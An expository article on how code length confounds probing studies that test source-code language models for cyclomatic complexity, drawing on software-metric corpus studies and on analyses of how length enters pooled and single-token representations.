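# Code length as a confound in probing tasks for source-code models

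## Probes, code complexity and confounds

Probing is a way of finding out what information a neural network holds about its input. A researcher feeds examples to a trained network and records the intermediate vectors it computes, which are called representations. The researcher then trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of each example from those vectors alone. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the vectors must carry information about the property or about something correlated with it. Researchers first used probes on models of human language, to look for properties such as verb tense and sentence length. Since 2021 they have also used them on models trained on source code.

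One of the properties that probing studies look for in code is structural complexity, roughly the number of branches and loops. Researchers use it because predicting it seems to require some grasp of how a program is organised. But complex code also tends to be long, so a probe can come close to the right complexity using only length, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did.

### From source code to a probe score

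Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes probing in terms of two functions. The original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output and produces a representation *h* at each layer. The probe *g* predicts some property *z* from *h*. When the input is code and the property is its complexity, probing takes five steps, similar to those Karmakar and Robbes (2023) describe in *INSPECT*.

1. Collect methods and their labels. A method is a named block of code inside a Java class; other languages call it a function. An analysis tool reads the source of each method and computes its complexity, and that number becomes the label.
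2. Run every method through the frozen model. The model breaks the text into tokens (names, pieces of names, symbols) and computes one vector per token at each layer. "Frozen" means that the model's own weights never change, here or later. If they did, the labels would teach the model about complexity, and the result would no longer describe what it had learned beforehand.
3. Take one summary vector per method at each layer. Methods differ in their number of tokens, and the probe needs an input of fixed size. Karmakar and Robbes take the vector of a special token that stands for the whole input, which in many models sits at the very start. The alternative is to average over all tokens, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) do in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* when they measure how far training changes each layer.
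4. Train a linear probe on these vectors. For a numeric label the probe is a weighted sum, with one weight for each entry of the vector and a constant added at the end. The models that Shi and colleagues study have 768 entries per vector, so such a probe has 769 numbers to learn. For a label with ten classes the probe holds ten such sums and picks the class whose sum comes out largest.
5. Test the probe on unseen methods. Karmakar and Robbes train on 60% of the methods, tune on 20% and report the score on the remaining 20%, separately for each layer.

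For numeric labels, the usual score is R², the share of the variance in the label that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Studies that treat complexity as a set of classes report accuracy, which is hard to interpret without the chance level, 10% for ten classes of equal size. With only two classes, many studies report AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

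Belinkov points out that any probing score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the model. A dataset in which the complex methods are also the long ones can therefore raise the score without any change in the model.

Researchers deliberately use linear probes because a larger probe might compute complexity itself from traces of the tokens in the representation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that success would then show only that the property can be computed from the representation, not that the representation encodes it. A linear probe takes only a weighted sum, so it can do little computation of its own. But it can still recover length if the representation's component along some direction grows steadily with the number of tokens. Karmakar and Robbes warn that a model might pick up a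 relationship between code length and complexity instead of representing complexity directly, and they offer simple probes as one safeguard. That safeguard seems unlikely to help here, since length is about the simplest property a representation could hold.

### Cyclomatic complexity

Probes for code complexity usually use cyclomatic complexity as the label. McCabe introduced it in *A Complexity Measure* (1976) because he wanted a better rule for dividing up programs than a limit on physical size, such as IBM's 50-line limit at the time. He pointed out that a 50-line program of 25 consecutive IF-THEN constructs would meet that limit but could have as many as 33.5 million paths.

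The measure starts from the control flow graph of a method. Each node is a piece of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible passage from one node to the next. With *e* edges and *n* nodes, the complexity of a single method is

v = e − n + 2

McCabe's general formula is e − n + 2p, where p is the number of separate graphs in a collection of routines. For a single method, p is 1.

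The result, v, is the number of linearly independent paths through the method. In *Structured Testing*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Watson and McCabe (1996) represent each path as a row of numbers recording how often it crosses each edge. v is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others.

For ordinary code, cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points plus one, so calculating it doesn't require drawing the control-flow graph. A straight run of code has one more node than it has edges, which gives a complexity of 1, and every two-way decision adds one more edge than it adds nodes, which raises the complexity by 1.

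The definition of a decision point can vary. An `if` or a `while` counts once, but McCabe counts conditions rather than statements, so `if (a && b)` adds two because it is equivalent to two nested `if`s. The code-analysis tool described in Qt's *Metric-McCabeComplexity* counts `if` statements, loops, conditional operators, `catch` clauses and non-empty `case` sections, but the list does not include `&&`.

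Some tools also leave out the final "plus one". By McCabe's definition every method scores at least 1, so Qt's figure is always above zero. Metrix++, an analyser for C++, C# and Java, lists its measure simply as McCabe's in its *Overview*, but 1,886 of the 2,446 code regions in the sample output of its *Workflow* have a value of 0. Karmakar and Robbes (2021) took the labels in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* from Metrix++, so the labels run from 0 to 9, where McCabe's count would run from 1 to 10. The shift changes no correlation or probe score and matters only when comparing label values across studies.

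### Two small methods

A longer method can be less complex than a shorter one. The first of these Java methods sets twelve fields, and the second keeps two of them within range.

```java
void reset() {
    width = 640;
    height = 480;
    depth = 24;
    left = 0;
    top = 0;
    zoom = 1;
    angle = 0;
    red = 255;
    green = 255;
    blue = 255;
    frame = 0;
    speed = 30;
}

void clamp() {
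    if (zoom < 1) zoom = 1;
    if (zoom > 8) zoom = 8;
    if (angle >= 360) angle = 0;
}
```

In the counts below, each name, number and symbol is one token, and each assignment and each condition is one node. The graph of `clamp` has an extra node for the exit.

| | `reset` | `clamp` |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 14 | 5 |
| Tokens | 54 | 36 |
| Edges | 11 | 9 |
| Nodes | 12 | 7 |
| Complexity (e − n + 2) | 1 | 4 |

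Counting the decisions and adding one gives the same results, 1 for `reset`, which has no decisions, and 4 for `clamp`, which has three. The graph of `clamp` has eight paths, since each condition can hold or fail, but only four are independent. One such set consists of the path on which no condition holds and the three paths on which exactly one does. The path on which only the first two conditions hold is then the sum of the paths for each condition alone, minus the path on which none holds. A thirteenth assignment in `reset` would add one node and one edge, leaving its complexity at 1.

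A probe that used only length would rank these two methods in the wrong order. Ordinary code contains few such pairs, so length still helps predict complexity and can confound a probe's results. Such pairs are rare more because of how people write code than because of McCabe's definition.

Decisions take up text. Each line of `clamp` that holds a condition takes ten tokens, and `clamp` is unusually terse; most Java programmers would give each `if` its own braces and spread it over three lines. Nine decisions in that style fill 27 lines before the method does anything else. Higher complexity therefore raises a method's minimum length, but code without branches can be any length. Watson and McCabe show a module of 282 lines with complexity 1, next to one of 30 lines with complexity 28. They take such cases as proof that the two measures are independent. That is true of the definitions, and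 it was a fair warning to managers who used a line limit to control complexity. But a probe learns from thousands of methods, so the typical method matters most. Long stretches of code without branches do occur, in set-up routines for example, but most long methods don't look like that.

The many tiny methods that fetch or set one value are at the other end of the scale, and they are both short and branchless. In the Metrix++ sample, which comes from a C++ library, 77% of the regions with a complexity value have no decision, and a separate table for length shows that about half of all regions have three lines of code or fewer. The two tables cover different sets of regions, so the overlap between short and branchless regions can't be determined from them. House rules also link length to complexity. Watson and McCabe observe that a limit on complexity also limits the amount of code in any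 one module, because programmers respond by splitting modules up. Several studies of large code collections have measured how strong the link is in practice.

### Four claims about length

Length is therefore a likely confound, meaning a property that correlates with the probed label and lets a probe score well without the probed information. If length and complexity have a correlation of r, a linear probe that recovers length perfectly, and nothing else, reaches an R² of r² for complexity. If r were 0.8, for example, R² would be 0.64, which would look good in a study that reported no baseline.

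The statement that "length matters" in a probing study can mean any of four things, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- Complexity labels correlate with length in the data.
- The representation contains length.
- The probe relies on length to predict complexity.
- The model relies on length when it does its own work, such as completing or summarising code.

Researchers can check whether code length correlates with complexity in a dataset without using a model, by counting each method's lines or tokens, computing its complexity and comparing the two. The result holds for that collection of methods and may differ for another. Balancing the classes, as Karmakar and Robbes do, does not remove the correlation, because in a set with 1,000 methods of each complexity, the 1,000 most complex can still be the longest.

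A second probe, trained to predict code length, can test whether the representation contains length. Barez and colleagues consider this a proper use of probing, which is good at establishing that information is present. They are more cautious about concluding from a low score that the information is absent.

Even if both of these hold, a complexity probe does not necessarily rely on length, because its weights may draw mainly on traces of the branches themselves. To find out, a researcher has to control for length, whether by scoring a length-only predictor on the same data, subtracting from the vectors whatever length predicts, or testing on methods of equal length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the first two approaches for a different label, whether the code that a model is about to write will be correct. It compares the AUC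 of its probe with that of a predictor that sees only the prompt's length, then runs the probe again after removing length from the vectors.

A more familiar check is the control task, in which the researcher assigns labels at random and measures how well the probe learns them. This measures the probe's capacity to memorise, but it cannot catch a probe that exploits length, because random labels are unrelated to length. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model saw a test during training, keeps the random labels but also requires the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone.

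*LPASS* (2025) shows how easy it is to overlook a probe's possible reliance on code length. As part of work on finding security flaws, it probes language models for cyclomatic complexity and argues that accurate predictions would indicate a grasp of structure, because complexity is harder to predict than the number of lines or tokens. Computing a method's exact complexity is indeed harder than counting its lines, but estimating it to within a point or two may not be, if the line count already narrows down the answer. A probe can earn a good part of its score from such estimates.

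Researchers train the probe separately from the original model, and Belinkov stresses that a probe's score leaves open whether the model uses the information the probe found. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how language models reason about code, similarly cautions that an outside readout may recover an answer from a layer without showing that the model's remaining layers could decode it too. A model might encode length, or a fairly accurate record of nesting, in its vectors without using it.

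Evidence on whether a model uses information has to come from intervention. Researchers alter the input, or remove or swap the relevant part of a representation, and check whether the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies the gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses, in networks that process sequences of brackets, which nest much as blocks of code do. Even an intervention can be inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model whose behaviour survives the removal of some information may have held the same information in a second place.

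## How closely length and complexity go together in real code

Software engineers were debating how closely code length and complexity are related decades before anyone trained a probe on code. If long code is nearly always complex, a line count is enough, and nobody needs to compute McCabe's cyclomatic complexity. Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988), concluded that for a large class of software, cyclomatic complexity is no more than a proxy for lines of code.

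The argument produced many measurements, which are useful for probing because they show how well a probe could score from length alone. Most published R² values for length and complexity range from 0.4 to 0.97, and much of that variation comes from how researchers selected, grouped and transformed the code.

### Whole files and single methods

Jay, Hale and colleagues (2009) argued in *Cyclomatic Complexity and Lines of Code* that the relationship between the two is linear and stable across languages and programming styles. Their models predicted roughly 90% of the variance in complexity from line counts alone.

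The 2009 figure describes whole files, though. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2016), who reviewed 33 papers in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* before taking their own measurements, report that the 2009 data came from Java, C and C++ files in 2,200 SourceForge projects. With line counts and complexity both converted to logarithms, R² was between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the language. It rose to between 0.87 and 0.97 only after a repeated median regression, which fits a line that outliers barely affect. Landman and colleagues did not use this method because they reasoned that line counts and complexity contain no random measurement error, so smoothing would hide real differences between pieces of code.

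For their own study, they measured individual methods and functions. The Java code came from Sourcerer, a large archive of open-source projects, and the C code came from the packages of Gentoo, a Linux distribution. After they removed tests, examples, third-party code and many duplicates, 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions remained. They counted every line that contained anything besides comments and white space. Their count of decisions included `&&` and `||`, which some tools ignore, but leaving these out changed R² by no more than 0.01.

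R² came to 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C. The best straight line for Java was

complexity = 0.92 + 0.15 × lines

or one more decision for every six or seven lines. Landman and colleagues concluded that the correlation is too weak to make complexity redundant. That answers an engineer who is choosing between two metrics. For someone reading probe scores, the same result means that a predictor with access to nothing but line counts already earns an R² of 0.40. And 0.40 is the minimum for length on these data, since the best curve always fits at least as well as the best straight line.

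### Scatter that grows with size

The Java figure covers very different kinds of method. Half of the methods have three lines or fewer, and 65% contain no decisions. Length predicts complexity less precisely as methods get longer. With rare exceptions, the complexity of 100-line methods ranges from 1 to about 40.

This growing scatter gives a few very long methods great influence, because a least-squares fit penalises the square of each error and theirs are the largest. When Landman and colleagues dropped the 882 longest of the 17.6 million Java methods, R² rose from 0.40 to 0.53. In C, dropping 313 functions raised it from 0.44 to 0.63. They also read ten very long Java methods and ten very long C functions, picked at random. Five of the Java methods and four of the C functions clearly came from a code generator.

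The table gives their results for different parts of the Java corpus. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether longer methods tend to be more complex, without assuming that the relationship is linear.

| Java methods included | Share of corpus | R² | R² on logarithms | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Up to 934 lines | 99.995% | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
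| Up to 77 lines | 99% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Up to 5 lines | 60% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 20 lines or more | 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 77 lines or more | 1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

For methods of up to five lines, a length-only predictor would make small errors despite the low R² of 0.07. Such short methods hardly differ in complexity, so a constant guess is usually right and there is little variance to explain.

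Every filter in a probing study therefore changes how strongly length correlates with complexity. Going by these figures, dropping methods that are too long for a model's input would raise the correlation, and dropping tiny methods would lower it. Balancing the classes also changes the mix of methods.

### What grouping and logarithms do

Landman and colleagues next added up complexity and lines over all the methods in each file. R² rose from 0.40 to 0.73 for Java and from 0.44 to 0.70 for C. When they counted every line in the file, including code outside the methods, R² was 0.64 for Java and 0.39 for C, where the amount of such code varies a lot.

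Adding up raises the correlation because a file with many methods has more lines and more decisions, whatever the methods look like. Suppose that length and complexity were completely unrelated in single methods, that each had a standard deviation equal to its mean, and that the methods in a file were independent of one another. If *n* is the number of methods in a file, the correlation between the file totals would still be

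r = Var(n) / (Var(n) + mean(n))

If files contain ten methods on average, with a standard deviation of ten, r is 100/110, or 0.91, and R² is 0.83. These numbers are invented, and the lengths of real methods vary far more than this example assumes. But the example shows that length and complexity can correlate strongly across files without correlating at all across methods.

*Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (Stavtsev and Bugayenko, 2024) found a correlation of 0.79 between a class's total complexity and its number of methods in 862,517 Java classes, without using line counts. Averaging can also produce a strong correlation. Landman and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Basili and Perricone of 517 pieces of Fortran code, in which length and complexity showed no correlation. When Basili and Perricone sorted the code into five groups by size,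 the group averages gave an R² of 0.94.

Taking logarithms of both counts also helps, and raises R² for single methods to 0.68 in Java and 0.71 in C. The straight line between the logarithms is a curve on the original scale. For Java it is

complexity = 0.52 × lines^0.65

so doubling the length of a method multiplies its predicted complexity by about 1.6. Logarithms shrink the giants, and they make the gap between complexities of 1 and 2 count as much as the gap between 20 and 40. Most of the gain then comes from telling tiny methods apart from all the others. Among Java methods of 20 lines or more, R² on logarithms is 0.20, which is lower than the 0.30 without them. Landman and colleagues also warn against comparing an R² on logarithms with an ordinary one, because the two measure shares of different variances.

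With both steps, R² reaches 0.87 for Java files and 0.84 for C files, at least as high as Jay and colleagues found before their median regression. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they use different units and scales. Landman and colleagues only conjecture that this explains the older results, because they could not rerun the analyses on the original data. Complexity probes read one vector per method, so the relevant figures are those for single methods.

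### One library, and a line forced through zero

There is a much higher figure for single routines, with no grouping or logarithms. Hopkins and Hatton (2019), in *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system*, analysed the NAG library, a collection of numerical routines in Fortran 77 with 3,659 subprograms and 266,123 executable lines. Their equation is

executable lines = 3.96 × complexity

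which they read as about one decision for every four executable lines. The adjusted R² is 0.925. (The adjustment is for the number of predictors and makes no real difference in a sample this large.) They describe the two measures as almost interchangeable.

Hopkins and Hatton forced the line through zero, so the equation has no constant term and R² has a different meaning. R² normally compares a line's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. For a line through zero, standard statistics software compares them with the errors from always guessing zero. That is a very poor guess for routines that average 73 lines, so almost any line looks good by comparison. Two unrelated positive quantities, each with a standard deviation half its mean, would have an R² of 0.64.

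The size of the inflation depends on how much the routines vary in length. Let *c* be the standard deviation of their lengths divided by the mean. Then, for the same line,

1 − R²(against the average) = (1 − R²(against zero)) × (1 + 1/c²)

The reported 0.925 becomes 0.85 if c is 1, 0.91 if c is 2, and 0.63 if c is 0.5. A value of at least 1 seems likely, because collections of code usually contain many short routines and a few very long ones. A line with a free constant would fit at least as well as these figures indicate. So forcing the line through zero inflates the result, but length and complexity probably still go together much more closely in this library than in the Java and C corpora.

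Part of the reason may be that the library is uniform. All of it does numerical work, and much of it follows the conventions of a single product. The way lines are counted also matters, because a count of executable lines leaves out declarations, which add length without adding decisions, whereas Landman and colleagues included them.

Recent code from a mix of projects falls in between. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"*, measured 604,000 methods from 49 popular projects in C++, TypeScript, Java, Rust and Python, and found an R² of 0.71 between lines and complexity. They excluded methods of three lines or fewer and the longest 1% in each project. These exclusions can't explain all of the difference from the earlier Java result, because Landman and colleagues got only 0.59 without the longest 1%, and lower figures when they also removed short methods.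 House style might explain some of the difference, since nearly all of the 49 projects limit line width, which makes a line a more consistent unit of size.

### The same confound in research on software metrics

Researchers who use metrics to predict faults encountered this problem long before probing researchers did. A class with more code has more places where a fault can occur, and it also scores higher on most metrics. A metric can therefore appear to predict faults when it only tracks size. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) demonstrated a strong effect of this kind in *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics* and questioned earlier validations, none of which had accounted for it. Tahir and Xiao (2021) report that Zhou and others found the same for most object-oriented metrics in 2014, and that both teams advise controlling for class size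 before judging any single metric.

Evanco (2003) disputed this diagnosis in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, arguing that a confounding variable must causally precede the variable it confounds, and that engineers cannot measure a class's size any earlier than many of the metrics. The objection matters for finding out what causes faults. It matters little for a probe, where the worry is only that length could produce the score, whether length or the metric came first.

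*Revisiting the Debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) divided complexity by lines of code to control for length in about 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects. Complexity per line still correlated with length, but negatively. Much of this correlation comes from the 1 that McCabe's measure adds to the number of decisions. A method with no decisions scores 1/3 per line if it has three lines and 1/30 if it has thirty. Removing the added 1 reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it. A probing study that used complexity per line as its label would probably still be confounded by length, with short methods scoring highest.

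The blog Shape of Code attributes the leftover correlation to assuming that complexity rises in proportion to length, and reports that the correlation disappears under a suitable non-linear adjustment. This fits the curve that Landman and colleagues found, and suggests that a linear adjustment may not fully remove the effect of length from a probe's data. Shape of Code's *Halstead McCabe a complicated formula for LOC* (2025) argues that McCabe's measure is just an indirect way of counting lines. It replaces complexity with a function of line count in the Maintainability Index, a formula that combines several metrics, and finds little change in the result. But the index gives complexity so little weight that almost any substitute would have produced a similar result. Ten extra decisions move the index by 2.3 points, while doubling the number of lines moves it by 11 through the line-count term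 alone.

In a better test, Chowdhury and colleagues fitted a model that used only a method's length to predict how often developers would revise it, then added one metric and checked whether the fit improved. They repeated this for other measures of change, such as the number of new lines. All seven of their metrics, including McCabe's, improved the predictions, though by amounts that varied widely between projects. For methods longer than 32 lines, some projects showed no improvement, but many of these had too few such methods to give a clear result. Complexity therefore provides some information that length does not, at least about future changes. This helps probing, because if length fully determined a label, probing for that label could never show that a model had learned about code structure.

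Experiments on people have the same weakness as studies of faults. Chowdhury and colleagues reexamined the code from an experiment by Johnson and others, in which developers read snippets faster when they followed rules such as limited nesting. The snippets that broke the rules were also much longer, so length may explain the difference in reading time. Chin and Holmes suspect that length confounds other studies of how well programmers understand code. In their data, length correlates strongly with nearly every measure that such studies use, including the number of calls to other methods (R² = 0.72) and the number of names (R² = 0.86). Complexity still varies among methods of similar length, and they suggest that this variation, together with small samples of code, is one reason the experiments contradict each other.

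Some of the clearest evidence on faults comes from *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from each function's documentation. The study counts warnings from automatic code checkers as defects, so longer code has more places where a defect can be recorded. In the human Java code, the rank correlation between complexity and defects was about 0.49, but it fell to 0.13 when a partial correlation held the number of lines constant. The correlation for nesting depth fell from about 0.49 to 0.15, and most of the others also shrank.

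Even the remaining 0.13 is hard to interpret, because the most frequent warning in the human Java code is that a method's cyclomatic complexity is too high. One of the few correlations that remain strong after the adjustment has a similar flaw. In C, functions with more parameters get more warnings about their interfaces (0.56 for human code), but most of those warnings come from a check for neighbouring parameters of the same type, which a function with one parameter cannot trigger.

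A measure that seems unrelated to size can also turn out to reflect it. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects to find out what makes a line survive. One candidate was the entropy of a line's characters, meant to measure how varied the text is. In an early version of the analysis, each additional unit of log entropy went with a 44% lower rate of deletion. A reader then suggested that entropy was only a proxy for size.

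The reader was right. A line of *n* characters can have at most log₂ *n* bits of entropy, a limit it reaches only if no character repeats, so longer lines can have higher entropy. In Gurov's data, the logarithm of length explains 75.2% of the variance in entropy. With length in the model, a one-standard-deviation change in the part of entropy that length does not predict changed the deletion rate by less than 1%. Gurov's rule of thumb is to be suspicious when a feature computed from text predicts better than the plain measurement behind it. Probing is a close parallel because a probe's input is also computed from the text, and it is far harder to interpret than a single entropy value.

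### From corpora to probes

The corpus studies show that complexity labels are confounded with length in ordinary code, and that the strength of the confound depends on the sample. In a linear fit, length alone explains 40% of the variance in complexity in one large set of methods and 71% in another. A probing study therefore needs to compute its own figure on the exact methods it uses, after all filtering and balancing. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written functions have roughly half the lines and half the complexity of human-written ones, so mixing the two in a dataset could strengthen the link between length and complexity.

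The correlation should also be computed with token counts, because the figures above use line counts and a language model receives tokens. A line with a condition in `clamp` takes ten tokens, while a plain assignment in `reset` takes four. Token counts might therefore correlate more strongly with the number of decisions than line counts do, in which case the published figures understate what a probe could gain from length.

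None of these studies examines a model's representations, so they don't show whether the vectors contain information about length, branches, or both. The scatter in the corpora does allow a separate test for branches. Sourcerer alone has about 104,000 Java methods of 100 lines or more, and complexity ranges from 1 to 40 at the same length, so researchers can find many methods that match in size but differ in structure.

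## How length enters the vectors that probes read

The summary vector that a probe reads usually contains some information about input length, even though code models aren't trained to output it. How that information gets there depends on how the researcher computes the vector. An average over all tokens depends arithmetically on the number of tokens. A single token's vector reflects length only if the model has encoded information about position or the other tokens in it.

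### Averages over all tokens

The vectors that a language model computes for different tokens tend to point in similar directions. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, work out what this does to averages. They write the vector of token *i* as

h_i = μ + σε_i

Here μ is a part that all tokens at a layer share, ε_i is random noise with mean zero and variance one in each of the vector's *d* entries, and σ sets the size of the noise. The average over *n* tokens is then

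h̄ = μ + (σ/√n) ε̄

where ε̄ is noise of the same kind. Averaging leaves the shared part as it was. The noise shrinks because independent errors partly cancel. A sum of *n* noise terms has *n* times the variance of one term, and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by n², which leaves a variance of 1/n and a typical size of 1/√n.

Longer texts therefore have averages closer to μ, and so closer to each other. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In many dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to μ, so the expected cosine between averages over *m* and *n* tokens is roughly

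cos ≈ 1 / (√(1 + ρ/m) × √(1 + ρ/n)), with ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

Here ‖μ‖ is the norm of μ, its length as a vector. The cosine rises with both *m* and *n*, whatever the texts are about.

If the vectors have 4,096 entries, a shared part with a norm of 10, and σ = 1, then ρ is about 41. Averaging over 25 tokens leaves noise with a norm of about 12.8, which is larger than the shared part, while averaging over 400 tokens leaves noise with a norm of 3.2. The expected cosine between two unrelated sequences is then 0.38 if both are short, 0.59 if one is short and the other long, and 0.91 if both are long.

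Mitra and Kumar used the same settings to test the formula on 200 pairs of random sequences, with no language model involved. One sequence in each pair had 100 vectors and the other had between 100 and 333. The cosine followed the formula, which gives values from 0.71 to 0.79 for these lengths.

The experiment confirms the arithmetic but overstates the effect of length. With ρ at 41, two single tokens would have a cosine of only 0.02, whereas Mitra and Kumar say that it often exceeds 0.5 in real models. At a cosine of 0.5, ρ is 1, and the three values in the example above become 0.96, 0.98 and 0.998. Length still raises similarity, but by a few hundredths. That can be enough to change the result of a comparison between texts that are all very similar, such as the same program in several languages.

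### Does code in other languages look like Python?

The paper's main test compares translations of the same program. Earlier work had reported that code models represent Java, JavaScript and Go similarly to Python. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems with solutions in all four languages and ran them through four code models. For each problem they computed "Python proximity", the similarity of the Python solution to a solution in another language, minus the similarity of the remaining languages' solutions to that same solution. They then tried to predict this score from the ratio of the smallest to the largest token count, the spread in the depth of the syntax trees (the nested structures a parser builds from code), and the share of tokens common to the languages.

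The length ratio alone explained 72% of the variance in CodeLlama-7B, 75% in its Python version, 67% in CodeLlama-13B and 52% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Adding the other two predictors raised these figures by at most one percentage point. Tree depth alone explained up to 9%, but nearly all of that disappeared once length was included.

They then replaced cosine similarity with centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which does not average the tokens. It takes two tables of token vectors, X and Y, whose rows correspond, and computes

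CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if tokens that resemble each other in one table do so to the same degree in the other. Two programs rarely have the same number of tokens, so Mitra and Kumar used only tokens that appear in both. In CodeLlama-7B, the three predictors together now explained 13% of the variance instead of 72%, and the standardised coefficient for length went from +0.86 to −0.37. The sign of the length effect thus depended on the choice of similarity measure.

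Mitra and Kumar consider only Python's privileged place an artifact. CKA between Python and the other languages is still 0.52 to 0.997, depending on the model, and they take this as real convergence.

The finding that length dominates the cosine score is well supported, but the explanation for Python's place is not. Mitra and Kumar say that Python looks close to everything because its solutions are short, yet by their own formula a shorter text should look less close. The positive coefficient is consistent with the formula, since Python proximity is highest where the lengths are most nearly equal, but this can't explain why a compact language would seem central. The CKA values also need some caution, because the paper is inconsistent about whether its version of CKA ignores a shift by μ. Standard CKA removes μ by first subtracting the average row from each table. If μ stayed in, it would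 by itself push CKA towards 1.

### From similarity scores to probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, not a cosine. In the equations above, the average vector has the same expected value, μ, at every length, so the expected value of any weighted sum of its entries doesn't depend on length either. Length changes only how widely the averages scatter around μ. A linear probe trained on unlimited data of this kind would therefore get an R² of 0 for length. A non-linear probe could do well by computing the norm, which in the example is 16.2 for 25 tokens and 10.5 for 400.

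Real summary vectors differ from this idealised case in ways that let a linear probe recover length. For example, researchers often divide each vector by its norm. The part along μ then becomes 0.62 for the short sequence and 0.95 for the long one, and a weighted sum can detect that difference.

Length also enters the averaged vector because some tokens occur a fixed number of times however long the code is. Every Java method has a name, a return type and an outer pair of braces. In the earlier examples, the six tokens of `void clamp() { }` make up a sixth of that method, while the equivalent six make up a ninth of the longer `reset`. These tokens therefore contribute less to the average for a longer method, which shifts it in a direction that a probe can learn.

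The token that many models put before every input is an extreme case. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found that in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, this token's vector is identical for every input and has about 14 times the norm of a typical token. They did not study averages, but their figure implies that including this token adds about half a typical token's norm to the average of a 25-token method, and less than a twentieth to that of a 400-token method.

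In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured the effect of length on vectors for Reddit comments rather than code. They cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and averaged each comment's token vectors from DeBERTa-v3, a general-purpose language model. The mean cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Subtracting the collection's average vector did not remove the effect, because very short and very long comments each occupied their own region.

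In one study, every comment vector was scaled to a norm of 1, and its cosine with the average direction of the collection correlated with the logarithm of comment length at 0.52 in DeBERTa and 0.60 in BGE, a model trained to compare texts. That one direction, chosen without reference to length, accounts for 27% and 36% of the variance in log length. Because the cosine is a weighted sum of the scaled vector's components, a probe trained to find length would do at least as well. The strength of the effect varies between models. In a third model, mpnet, shortening the comments barely changed their similarity.

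Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that averaging pulls vectors together only to the extent that the things being averaged differ, and argue that length is therefore not the real cause of the crowding. In one experiment they held the number of sentences at ten and varied how closely related the sentences were. The more varied the sentences, the further the vector of the whole text lay from those of its parts (rank correlation 0.88). This fits the noise formula, since identical tokens would have no noise to cancel. It also suggests that token count overstates the effect for repetitive code. The twelve assignments in `reset` are nearly identical, so averaging them probably cancels less noise than averaging twelve unrelated lines would. But longer texts usually contain more variety, and a probe can exploit the crowding whether length or variety produces it.

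### The vector of a single token

Using a single token's vector instead of an average does not remove the effect of length. Mitra and Kumar compared 400 captions of varying length with one fixed image in CLIP, a model that represents both text and images. When they used the end token's vector to represent each caption, caption length explained 21% of the variance in similarity. When they averaged the token vectors instead, it explained less than 1%.

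A single token's vector can contain information about length in two ways. It may encode the token's position, which for the last token of a method equals the method's length. Length information may also come from other tokens through attention, the step in which a model updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from the others.

Some models supply position directly, as GPT-2 does by adding a learned position vector to each token vector before the first layer (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). Most newer models use rotary encoding, which affects only how strongly two tokens attend to each other and depends on the distance between them, not on their absolute positions. The vectors in these models still end up containing position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* fed random tokens to Pythia, a family of rotary models, so that only position varied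 systematically, and recovered a characteristic average vector for each place in the sequence.

Attention can create position information that its input lacks, because in most generative models it is causal, meaning that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that one attention layer is enough. Suppose that the start token has a 1 in some entry, all other tokens have a 0 there, and every token attends equally to everything it can see. The token at position *t* then averages one 1 and *t* − 1 zeros, which gives 1/*t*. With a start token in front, the last token of `clamp` would get 1/37 and that of `reset` 1/55.

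The proof shows what a model could do, and probes suggest that trained models do something similar. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found that probes could predict position in models that receive no position information. The paper conjectures that causal attention lets a model infer how many tokens each token can attend to, and that models with two-way attention, where every token attends to the whole text, could not learn positions this way. Those models could still learn length, because with equal attention over the whole text, the same construction gives every token 1/n, which identifies the text's length but not the token's position.

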